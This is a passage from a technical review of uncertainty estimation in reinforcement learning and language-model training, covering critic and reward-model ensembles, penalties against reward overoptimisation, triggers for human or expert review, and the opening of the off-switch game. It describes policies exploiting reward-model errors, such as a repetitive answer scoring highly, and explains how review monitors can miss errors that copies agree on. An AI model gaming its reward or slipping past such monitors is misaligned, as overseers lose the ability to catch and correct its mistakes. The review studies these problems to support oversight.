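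The theorem requires noise large enough that the standard deviation of the sampled weights grows as H√d. The factor H is reasonable because values can be as large as H, but the factor √d is there to widen the distribution so that the sampled values are optimistic often enough. With 100 features, it makes the spread ten times wider. The stated bound can also fail with a probability of about 12%. As a remedy, the researchers draw several value functions and use the highest prediction, which adds more optimism.

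For deep networks, Ishfaq and colleagues combined the noise with Adam. On chains of 25 to 100 states, a task similar to deep-sea but simpler, the method kept earning high returns as the chains grew longer, while bootstrapped DQN quickly got worse. On eight Atari games that are hard to explore, it was competitive with seven other methods and had a strong advantage in Gravitar and Venture. Changing the temperature, which scales the width of the sampled distribution, made little difference to the returns in a third game, Qbert, so high returns can't show that the width was right.

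A follow-up, *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (Ishfaq, Tan and colleagues, 2024), improves exploration by deliberately changing the distribution it samples from. Compared with the ordinary posterior, the new distribution gives extra weight to value functions that predict a high reward from the starting state. Combined with a sampler that uses momentum, this approach earned close to the maximum return on chains of every length tested. The regret bound covers general classes of value function, but it includes a penalty for sampling error that the researchers can control only in the linear case.

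Optimism helps exploration because experience corrects it. The agent tries an overrated action, sees what happens and lowers its estimate of the action's value. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that estimates of value uncertainty generally contain errors, but even biased ones help exploration. When the spread of value estimates is used to trigger human review, however, a spread that is too small isn't corrected this way, because nobody looks at the missed cases.

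### Measuring the coverage of value intervals

*Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measured calibration by counting how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. When the value function was a lookup table with exact updates, coverage approached 95% as the data grew. The researchers then tested a larger problem, where the algorithm estimated many values by interpolating between others. The table shows coverage for the value averaged over starting states. Each row is a different exploration policy, defined by how often it chose action 1. The amount of data increases from left to right.

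| Probability of action 1 | Least data | | | Most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 35% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 80% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 30% | 28% | 29% |

A small change in how the agent explored reduced the intervals' final coverage from 94% to 29%, and more data did not restore it. An agent's policy changes throughout training, so intervals that pass a test at one point may fail later. Conformal guarantees may also fail in this setting, as *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) acknowledges of its own method for training agents.

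*BCPPO* (2026), a method for training agents under safety limits, is similarly cautious about disagreement. It trains several critics, which are value functions that guide policy training, to predict future costs from different random subsets of the data. They can disagree because of limited data or unstable training, and the paper stresses that neither proves an action unsafe. The method uses disagreement only to make policy updates more careful, with a coefficient the user sets.

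### Critics in language-model training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning, uses a critic to predict the final reward at each token. It makes choices more likely if they lead to more reward than the critic predicted. Many recent methods omit the critic to save computation, but some work from 2025 restores it and uses disagreement between several critics.

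In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) first trained two critics from the same small pretrained model on the same data. The critics behaved almost identically, so their disagreement contained hardly any information. The researchers then divided the policy's answers to each prompt between the critics, which made their predictions clearly different.

Training two critics on separate data can, in principle, give a fair estimate of the error they don't share. If their errors are independent and have equal variance, half the gap between their predictions has the same variance as the error in their average. But the critics still share a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a policy, so the gap doesn't reflect the errors they have in common, as is also true of finetune ensembles. A variance estimate from two critics is also very noisy, with a relative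 error of 141% by the formula used earlier for ensembles.

Liu and colleagues used the disagreement to decide what the policy should learn from. Skipping the policy update on the 20% of tokens with the least disagreement raised accuracy on maths problems by about 6 points when each answer was used for several updates. In a separate test, excluding the tokens with the most disagreement from a bonus that encourages varied output raised accuracy by about 7 points. These tokens were typically adverbs and interjections that had no bearing on the reasoning, so a trigger that sent the highest-disagreement tokens to a person could waste much of that person's time. Liu and colleagues describe their critics as calibrated, but their main tests measure the policy's accuracy, and they leave the effect of critic settings on calibration to future work.

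Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, instead gave one critic several output heads, each of which could train on a random subset of the data. They rewarded the policy for reaching places where the heads disagreed. For linear Markov decision processes, they prove that this disagreement consistently estimates a standard exploration bonus, which is larger for rarely visited combinations of features. In their experiments, disagreement fell during training and was lower on the training problems than on two sets of unfamiliar questions. One would expect both results from epistemic uncertainty, but they are averages and don't show whether disagreement identifies the critic's mistakes.

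Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 46.5% with ordinary PPO to 48.5% with four heads and 48.6% with sixteen. The four heads all trained on the full data, so their result did not depend on random subsets, which are the basis of the Bayesian interpretation. With half the data per head, accuracy was 48.4%. Dai and colleagues also report a "calibration collapse" during training, but this concerns the policy's confidence in its own answers, not the critic.

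SWA and SWAG would face another difficulty if applied to a critic, because the value a critic predicts changes with the policy. Suppose a policy's success rate on some problem rises from 20% to 40% and then 60%, and a developer saves the critic at each point. Every saved critic could be exactly right when saved, yet their predictions would average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points. That spread would come from the policy's progress, not from any error in the current critic. Weight averaging is safer when the policy stays fixed, since all the saved critics then predict the same quantity.

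On tasks with checkable answers, a developer could test a critic directly by comparing its predictions with the policy's success rate from each partial answer, as Park and colleagues did for process reward models. The same data would show whether critics disagree more where their average prediction is wrong. The developer would have to repeat the test as the policy changed.

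## What happens when a policy is optimised against an uncertain reward

When developers train a policy, they can lower the reward for answers whose reward model scores are uncertain. If this stops the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, that is some evidence that the uncertainty tracks those mistakes. Training a policy this way is also a harder test of the uncertainty than scoring a fixed set of answers. A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a reward model has to stay reliable on the answers that optimisation finds, which may be rare or absent in its training data.

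### Why optimisation finds the errors

Picking the highest-scoring of n answers inflates the winner's score, as in the earlier best-of-64 experiment. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a reward model's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the winner's score is too high by at most

√(2v log n)

on average, where v is the variance of the errors. With 12,500 answers, the limit is 4.3 standard deviations. Averaging the five copies in the earlier example, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, lowers the limit only to 4.0.

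Subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the score helps, but selection also favours answers whose uncertainty is underestimated. A variance estimated from five models has a relative error of 71%. If the scores are Gaussian, the estimate is less than a tenth of the true variance for about one answer in 57, or roughly 220 of the 12,500. An overrated bad answer in this group would avoid most of the penalty.

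Reinforcement learning is harder still, because each update changes which answers the policy produces next. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the same limits on the errors still hold given everything seen so far. They acknowledge that this condition can fail during policy training.

### Three rules from one expression

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into a single reward:

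- the mean score, which ignores disagreement
- the minimum score, which trusts the most critical model
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one expression. They treat the ensemble's scores for an answer as a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary tries to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The adversary's best option is to multiply the probability of each score r by e^(−r/β) and rescale the results to sum to one. The expected reward plus the adversary's cost is then

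pessimistic reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the adversary barely changes p, and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If p is Gaussian with variance σ², the expression equals the mean minus σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). In ordinary policy training, β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting policy. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both, so λ no longer needs tuning.

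The Gaussian formula is only an approximation when the scores are not Gaussian. If eight of ten reward models score an answer at +1 and two score it at −2, the mean is 0.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| Rule | Reward at β = 1 | Reward at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exact pessimistic reward | −0.57 | −1.6 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Minimum | −2 | −2 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low-scoring models from 20% to 83%, and the shortcut gives a reward that is slightly too high. At β = 0.25, the shortcut gives −2.8, which the ensemble doesn't justify because no model scored the answer below −2.

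Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a few scores give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is imprecise. With five models, β = 0.25 and a true variance of 1, the penalty should be 2 points, but its estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points.

Pessimism is also a choice and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives the same expression with both signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward. For the ten models at β = 1, this optimistic reward is 0.79.

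The minimum and the variance penalty both require scores on a common scale. If two copies differ only by a free constant, the higher-scoring copy never affects the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres the implicit rewards of several DPO policies before taking their minimum. It centres each policy's rewards using answers to the same prompt from data that the policy did not train on.

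If all ten models wrongly score an answer at +1, every rule in the table gives it a reward of +1.

### Tests against a "gold" reward model

To measure whether a rule works, researchers need a true reward to compare with. Coste and colleagues treated the scores of a "gold" reward model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers to about 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels, mostly with 44 million parameters. Each ensemble contained five models finetuned with different seeds. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

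They first used the ensembles to select the best of up to 12,500 answers. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70 to 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, selecting by the ensemble's mean eventually lowered the gold reward as the number of answers grew, but selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not.

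These percentages depend on where the gold reward's zero lies, which is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is 75%, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be 21%. Win rates avoid this problem, and they show smaller gains. With flipped labels, the answer selected by the ensemble beat the one selected by a single reward model about 58% of the time under all three rules. The mean ignores disagreement but did as well as the other two rules, so averaging explains most of this gain.

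Penalties mattered more in reinforcement learning. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and flipped labels, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single reward model 56% of the time, compared with 63% for policies trained with the variance penalty. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in gold reward, but preventing it also required a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for departing from the starting policy. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the final gold reward.

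An ordinary validation test would not have identified the vulnerable reward models. In best-of-n selection, gold reward did not decline with the single reward model that had the highest loss on held-out comparisons, but it did with others that had lower losses.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a similar benefit from three scoring heads on one shared network. Scores from a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model declined less with the three heads than with a single reward model.

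### Adapters and Bayesian reward models

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles of five LoRA adapters, which need fewer computing resources. They found that ordinary adapters were too similar, so they added a training term that pushes the adapters' weight matrices apart. They then took the standard deviation of the five scores, measured relative to its running average, and subtracted it from the reward.

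On Reddit summaries labelled by a gold model, the ordinary and diversified ensembles had the same accuracy, 69.7%, and almost the same reported calibration error, 48.0% and 48.1%. But during policy training, the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly at first, and then hardly distinguished good answers from those of an over-optimised policy. The diversified ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. With the penalty, the gold reward no longer declined.

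Those calibration errors are hard to interpret, however. Zhai and colleagues rescaled the score gaps and appear to have grouped pairs by how far the preferred answer led or trailed. If so, nearly all the pairs in a group are ranked correctly, or nearly all are ranked wrongly. The calibration error then mostly measures how close the probabilities are to 50%, so it could easily miss a real difference in calibration.

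*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* gives an example of the problem these penalties address. When asked to name a company that gives back to the community, a policy that had been trained for too long repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality" until its answer ended. The reward model scored the answer at 7.1, while the gold model scored it at −0.9.

The paper used a Laplace approximation over LoRA weights to estimate uncertainty, then selected from up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the estimated reward improved the gold reward. The penalty grew as selection became stronger, as one would expect if the selected answers were increasingly unfamiliar.

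Ensembles whose members each had a Laplace posterior did better still. Their combined penalty assumes that the members' errors are independent, and it ignores how much the members' scores differ. Suppose there are five members, each with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The combined penalty uses 0.22 for the standard deviation of the error in their average, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the correct value is 0.46. A developer could hide this mistake by choosing a larger multiplier.

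### Smaller steps where the models disagree

Policy training normally penalises every departure from the starting policy at the same rate. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* instead multiplies the penalty for each answer by the variance of that answer's score, so answers with uncertain scores stay close to their original probabilities, whether their scores are high or low.

The paper illustrates the idea with a choice between three answers, where the worst answer has the least certain score. Over 1,000 simulated sets of scores, ordinary training gave a policy worse than random choice 39% of the time, while the variance-aware method did so less than 1% of the time. But the simulation gave the variance-aware method the correct variances, which a real ensemble may not do.

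In the main ensemble experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with each method. They calculated the rewards and variances from the ten scoring layers described earlier, and used a separate reward model built on Llama 3 as the true reward.

| | Ordinary training | Variance-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of true reward between runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
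| Share of runs worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The difference in mean reward was not statistically significant, so the benefit was greater consistency. Uninformative variances might also have produced this benefit. The ten layers' score variances averaged above 4 on benchmark data, and multiplying the penalty by numbers that large keeps the whole policy closer to its starting point. Comparing the method with an equally strong but uniform penalty would show how much the individual variances contributed.

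### Human preferences and checkable answers

The evidence is weaker when the labels come from people. In the earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, finetune ensembles gave only small gains. According to Hahami and colleagues, that study also found that an ensemble's minimum can do worse than its mean when the ensemble is too small or its members are too similar.

Zhai and colleagues kept the human labels in a second experiment, on helpful replies, and their penalty again improved the results. But another reward model judged those results, and its training data included the same human preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes.

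Afrin and Shihab used school maths problems, so that a program could check the final answers instead of a learned judge. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models scored them. On 120 test problems, the minimum and the variance penalty each selected a correct answer 13 times, compared with 12 for the plain mean and 9 for the best single reward model. None of the rules was significantly better or worse than the mean. Compared with the average single reward model, using all five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The test was small, and only 3% of the generated answers were correct, so it could have missed a modest benefit from penalising disagreement.

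The design of the gold-model experiments helps explain why their results are stronger. If the gold model overrates long answers, a reward model that learns to do the same makes no error by the experiment's definition. Random label flips don't introduce a shared bias either. With 25% of labels flipped, the answer the gold model prefers still wins 75% of the time, so enough data would reveal the gold model's ranking. Most of the remaining error comes from limited data and training noise. Separately trained copies of the reward model can disagree about this kind of error, but not about a bias that human raters share.

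### What a successful penalty reveals about calibration

A penalty can work with badly calibrated uncertainty, as long as it is larger for the answers that optimisation would otherwise exploit. Suppose every reported variance is a quarter of the correct value. A developer who tunes λ can make it four times as large and get the same policy as with the correct variances. But intervals built from the reported variances would be half as wide as they should be. If the errors are Gaussian, intervals meant to contain the true reward 95% of the time would contain it only 67% of the time.

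Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for miscalibration in this way, and that calibration becomes essential if λ is fixed at 1/(2β). Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, so the results can't show which size of variance is correct.

For variance-aware optimisation, how much the variance differs between answers matters more than how high it is overall. In a simulation by Banerjee and Gopalan, this method cut the standard deviation of the policy's returns from 0.13 to 0.04 when the score variances ranged from 3 to 100. When they ranged from 70 to 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

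Reward hacking can also decrease without an estimate of uncertainty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finetunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, alternating its updates with those of a policy that selects high-scoring answers. To test whether measured uncertainty adds anything beyond general caution, researchers could shuffle the uncertainty values among answers to the same prompt and train a second policy with them, keeping it as close to the starting policy as the first. If the real values gave better results than the shuffled ones, they would contain information about which answers the reward model overrates.

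Even then, using the uncertainty as a penalty could make it less useful as a trigger for human review. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels, the variance between reward models rose about 2.5-fold during training on their mean reward, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty had steered the policy away from answers that the models disagreed about. The remaining mistakes are more likely to be ones that the models agree on, so a trigger that relies on the same ensemble would seldom send them to a person.

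## Using uncertainty to abstain or call for review

A trigger only has to select the right cases, so it can work despite some errors that would make an interval unreliable. If a badly chosen step size makes every spread three times too wide, the order of the cases doesn't change. A threshold set on the same scores also triples, so the trigger selects the same cases. Errors in the shape of the uncertainty still matter because they rank the wrong cases highest.

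### Setting a threshold

To build a trigger, a developer chooses an uncertainty score, calculates it for held-out cases with known answers, and sorts the cases by score. Each possible threshold has a coverage, which is the share of cases the system decides itself, and a selective risk, which is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Suppose a reward model misjudges 200 of 1,000 comparisons. If the system sends the 500 most uncertain comparisons for review and 50 mistakes remain among the other 500, the risk at 50% coverage is 10%, down from 20% at full coverage. An uninformative score would leave about 100 mistakes, and the risk would stay at 20%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it means a better uncertainty score.

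Calibration does not ensure a good curve. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to state its confidence with each answer. They rewarded one version for calibrated confidence and another for ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones, with the largest penalties for the most confident mistakes. On questions like those in training, the calibrated version had a calibration error of 5%, but only 53.5% of its most confident tenth of answers were correct. The version trained for ranking had a calibration error of 24%, but 66.0% of its most confident tenth were correct.

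They then set thresholds for medical exam questions, aiming for 75% accuracy on the answers the model kept. The calibrated version met the target on 1,272 validation questions, with 81.0% accuracy, but fell short on 1,273 test questions, with 72.2%. The version trained for ranking scored 78.9% on both. These percentages come from very few answers. The calibrated version kept less than 2% of the questions, and its test result was 13 correct answers out of 18, when 14 would have met the target. A strict threshold leaves so few cases that a developer needs a large held-out set to check it.

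The most uncertain case is not always the best one to review, because the reviewer may find it hard too. Suppose a reward model has a 40% chance of being wrong about one case and a reviewer has a 35% chance. On another case, the chances are 20% and 2%. Reviewing the first reduces the chance of error by 5 percentage points, and reviewing the second reduces it by 18. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly says that, for methods that learn when to defer, the best rule accounts for the reviewer's performance rather than simply deferring where the model is least certain.

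### A budget of 1,000 reviews

Rare errors are harder to catch. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, 100 of them are harmful, and people have time to review 1,000. Random checks would find one harmful decision on average. Suppose an uncertainty score places 30 of the harmful decisions in its top 1%. Reviewing that 1% finds 30 times as many as random checks would, but it also produces 970 false alarms and misses 70 harmful decisions. The rate of harm among unreviewed decisions falls from 0.1% to 0.07%.

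Extra reviews help much less if the system is confident about the remaining errors. Suppose all the copies make the same mistakes on the other 70 harmful decisions, so that these decisions get scores like those of ordinary ones and are scattered evenly through the other 99,000.

| Decisions reviewed | Harmful decisions found | Harmful decisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 64 |
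| 50,000 | 65 | 35 |
| 86,000 | 90 | 10 |

In the first 1,000 reviews, people find one harmful decision for every 33 they check, and after that about one for every 1,400. If policy training has steered the system away from answers on which the copies disagree, the remaining errors may have lower uncertainty scores than typical decisions. Reviewing the most uncertain decisions first would then find fewer errors than checking at random.

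Thirty is probably optimistic for disagreement between finetuned copies. Gleave and Irving measured a rank correlation of 0.36. If the 100 largest errors are the harmful ones, only about 12 of them would be in the top 1,000 at that correlation, under the same Gaussian assumption as before.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

The reviewer can also be another AI system. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a fast reward model for most comparisons and sent the uncertain ones to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering. Their reward model takes both answers as input and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the free constant. They built it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and trained it on 6,766 preference pairs.

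Its uncertainty score measures how far a new pair is from the training data. The method, called a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), has three steps:

1. During training, limit how much certain layers can stretch their inputs, so that distances inside the network stay meaningful.
2. Pass the network's final internal state through a fixed set of random cosine functions, which gives a list of features φ, and learn weights on those features.
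3. After training, go through the data once more to calculate Σ, the posterior covariance of those weights. The uncertainty of a new pair is u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where λ is a scaling factor.

This method resembles the Bayesian linear layer in *RewardUQ*, but its cosine functions allow a case midway between two familiar kinds to be more uncertain than both, which the linear layer does not. It uses one network and one pass per comparison, and doesn't compare seeds, masks or saved weights. Its success is therefore evidence for acting on a reward model's uncertainty, but not for using training noise to measure it.

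The researchers compared this trigger with one that sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
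| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty score beat random choice at every threshold tested, but its advantage on RM-Bench was modest. Sending the most uncertain 10.7% of pairs to the judge produced 18% of the improvement possible from sending the whole set. On RewardBench's safety questions, however, random choice did better at the largest budget, with 91.6% accuracy against 90.0%.

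The judge also took longer over uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls could take more time. When 24.1% of RewardBench pairs were sent to the judge, the evaluation took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 with random ones. Choosing pairs by uncertainty still reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random choice needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a policy on about 20,000 prompts. Without the judge, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge during training raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of random pairs raised it to 28.5%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, both methods reached a best score of 7.71, but random choice did so with about a third as many calls to the judge. The gains in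 the final policy were small, despite the clear improvement in the reward model's accuracy.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which an AI judge would request further guidance when unsure. The judge would be cheaper, and often weaker, than the system it oversees. This arrangement requires well-calibrated uncertainty, but the paper describes language models as unreliable at reporting their own. Standard methods for estimating uncertainty are often hard to scale to such models, so the paper suggests alternatives such as checking whether a model's answers stay consistent or examining its internal activations. The proposal is a research plan, and the paper does not describe a working trigger. None of these studies documents a developer using disagreement between reward models to call for human review of a deployed system.

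### Handing control to an expert

Robotics researchers have tested triggers that do use training noise. In a method called DAgger, a novice policy learns to imitate an expert. The two take turns controlling a robot, and the expert's choices in the situations they reach become new training data. Letting the novice act exposes it to unfamiliar situations, but the novice may crash the robot.

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses dropout to decide whether the novice policy or the expert acts. At each step the novice proposes many actions, each with a different dropout mask, and it keeps control if enough of them are close to the expert's action. In a simulated running task, where at least 60% of the actions had to fall within a distance of 0.3, the expert and novice together scored about as well as the expert alone. The other rules that let the novice act lowered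 the score. But this rule needs the expert's action at every step, so a system can't use it to decide when to call an expert who isn't already watching.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) separated the two parts of the decision. Its "discrepancy" rule lets the novice act if its action is close to the expert's. Its "doubt" rule lets the novice act if several separately trained networks agree, which requires no input from the expert. On a simulated pendulum, the thresholds were set so that each rule let the novice act in the same number of states. The doubt rule let it act near states in the training data, while the discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where it happened to agree with the expert. In the running task, the doubt rule produced a better novice for the same loss in the novice and expert's combined score. Using both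 rules together was safer than using either alone.

This is some of the clearest evidence that disagreement between retrained copies can work as a trigger. The trigger relies on experts keeping well away from danger, so that familiar states are safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when a task requires passing close to danger, and they give no method for choosing the thresholds. The assumption also fails for reward models if raters rewarded a familiar fault such as long-windedness, because all the copies may then agree on it. In a separate test on a simple curve, Menda and colleagues rescaled every method's spread to the same total so that they compared only its shape. The ensemble's spread looked more like a Gaussian process's than dropout's did.

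### Predicting a fall into lava

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether disagreement between value functions helps predict catastrophes. They trained five agents from different random starting weights on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. In their version, falling into lava counted as a catastrophe. On 1,000 new levels, they predicted catastrophes from a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of the five value estimates, so that a human could intervene.

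For agents trained on 10 levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or for agents trained on 25 levels. One step of warning is often too little for a human to help, because once an agent has jumped towards lava, nothing it does in mid-air can stop it from falling in a few steps later.

A simpler use of the copies had mixed results. In a small grid world with lava, where a wrong move immediately causes a catastrophe, averaging the value estimates of nine networks reduced catastrophes. In CoinRun, combining the five agents' action choices made no significant difference.

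### Asking for help after the mistake

Timing was also a problem in a test of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, but the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. When the agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, an expert agent chose its next action.

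Help improved the results, but triggers based on the agent's action probabilities mostly fired at the wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Asking for help at random moments, at the same rate, worked significantly better than these triggers and about as well as using an anomaly detector on either the screen or the agent's internal features. The researchers suspect that random requests often brought help early in a level, before the agent had gone wrong.

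Two triggers were trained on the test levels themselves to find out how well a trigger could do. One took the screen as input and triggered help requests in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other took only the agent's internal features as input and learned to trigger requests near ledges, in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without. Both did far better than random requests, but the second apparently could not detect the coin, which suggests that the agent's features didn't represent it.

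These triggers use one agent's action probabilities or features, so they do not test training noise. But retraining with new seeds might not have helped, because the coin and the wall always appeared together in training, like the two features in the earlier reward model. Every copy could learn to run to the wall without representing the coin.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger comparison by the same group, tested 23 methods of asking for help in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and robot tasks. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well.

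The researchers also looked for the cause of the poor results. A developer can't set a threshold on test tasks they don't have, so the team had set it in a simulation, training a deliberately weak novice and using the real novice as its expert. Choosing thresholds on the real test tasks instead made little difference in most environments. But in 10 of the 19, results improved substantially when the team replaced the threshold rule with a network trained on the test tasks to decide when to ask the expert. The poor results therefore came mainly from relying on simple rules based on a single score, rather than from the choice of threshold.

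Language-model agents have done better. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model acted in text-based household tasks and passed a step to a larger one when the probabilities it gave to the words of its chosen action were too low. It passed on about 15% of steps. With Qwen3-80B as the smaller model and GPT-5.2 as the larger, the pair completed 80.8% of tasks, compared with 77.0% when steps were passed on at random and 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. The best uncertainty score beat random handover in every model pair tested.

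Such a score is still a weak detector of rare errors. In a preliminary test by Piatrashyn and colleagues, a randomly chosen wrong step scored higher on uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one 71% of the time at best. At that accuracy, if both kinds of step have Gaussian scores with equal variance, only about 6 of the 100 harmful decisions would rank in the top 1,000. The score works in household tasks because wrong steps are common there (36% of those tested).

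In the household tasks, the handovers also came mostly late in an episode, when the smaller model was already in trouble. This was acceptable because the larger model could often still finish the task. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that if an early error is irreversible, help is most useful before the agent commits to an action. An agent that sends emails or deletes files would need to trigger the handover before it acts.

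### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal methods can set a threshold for review as well as the width of reward intervals. Suppose a developer wants to catch at least 90% of harmful decisions and has 99 known examples. They calculate each example's uncertainty score and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. By the same ranking argument as for reward intervals, a new harmful decision that is exchangeable with the examples scores below the threshold, and so escapes review, 10% of the time.

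The guarantee doesn't limit the number of reviews, though. In the review-budget example, catching 90% of harmful decisions would mean flagging about 86,000 of the 100,000 decisions. Collecting the 99 examples would also require a developer to label about 99,000 randomly chosen decisions, if one in a thousand is harmful.

Further policy training also voids this guarantee because it breaks exchangeability. Suppose the policy learns a new kind of harmful answer that every copy of the reward model scores highly, and this kind now makes up half of all harmful answers. If none of these answers reaches the threshold, the trigger catches 45% of harmful answers instead of 90%, and the drop doesn't show in its scores.

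Some methods adjust the threshold as new labels arrive. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, had a robot put an interval around each of its planned actions and ask for help when the interval was wide. When an expert shows the correct action, the robot updates the interval's width q:

q_new = q + (γ/p) × (miss − α).

Here "miss" is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, and α is the target miss rate. γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of getting a label at that step. With α at 10%, one miss widens the interval by as much as nine hits narrow it. Dividing by p gives more weight to labels from steps where getting one was unlikely.

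The researchers prove that the long-run miss rate approaches α for any sequence of cases, without assuming exchangeability. In one experiment, after a robot had learned to wipe away a line drawing with straight strokes, the expert switched to a zigzag. With the new method, the robot asked for more help than with EnsembleDAgger and learned the zigzag faster. Disagreement between copies is a poor signal of this kind of change because the scene still looks familiar and only the expert's actions differ. For the same reason, copies of a reward model trained on old judgements could still agree after people's preferences had changed.

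The guarantee covers only the long-run average, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. The method also needs labels from cases the system didn't flag, which are scarce when errors are rare. In the review-budget example, people could spend 200 of their 1,000 reviews on random unflagged decisions. With 70 harmful decisions among about 99,000, those 200 checks would have only a 13% chance of finding at least one.

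## Whether uncertainty makes a system defer to people

A review trigger is an external control that hands a decision to people whatever the system would have chosen. Some researchers hope that uncertainty could also give the system its own reason to defer. If a system aims to give people what they want but is unsure what that is, letting them decide can serve that aim. In the mathematical model of this idea, the size of the uncertainty determines whether the system asks, so a badly calibrated spread changes its behaviour.

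### The off-switch game

The model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. It has two players, a human and a robot that tries to maximise the human's utility. The robot is considering an action with utility U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

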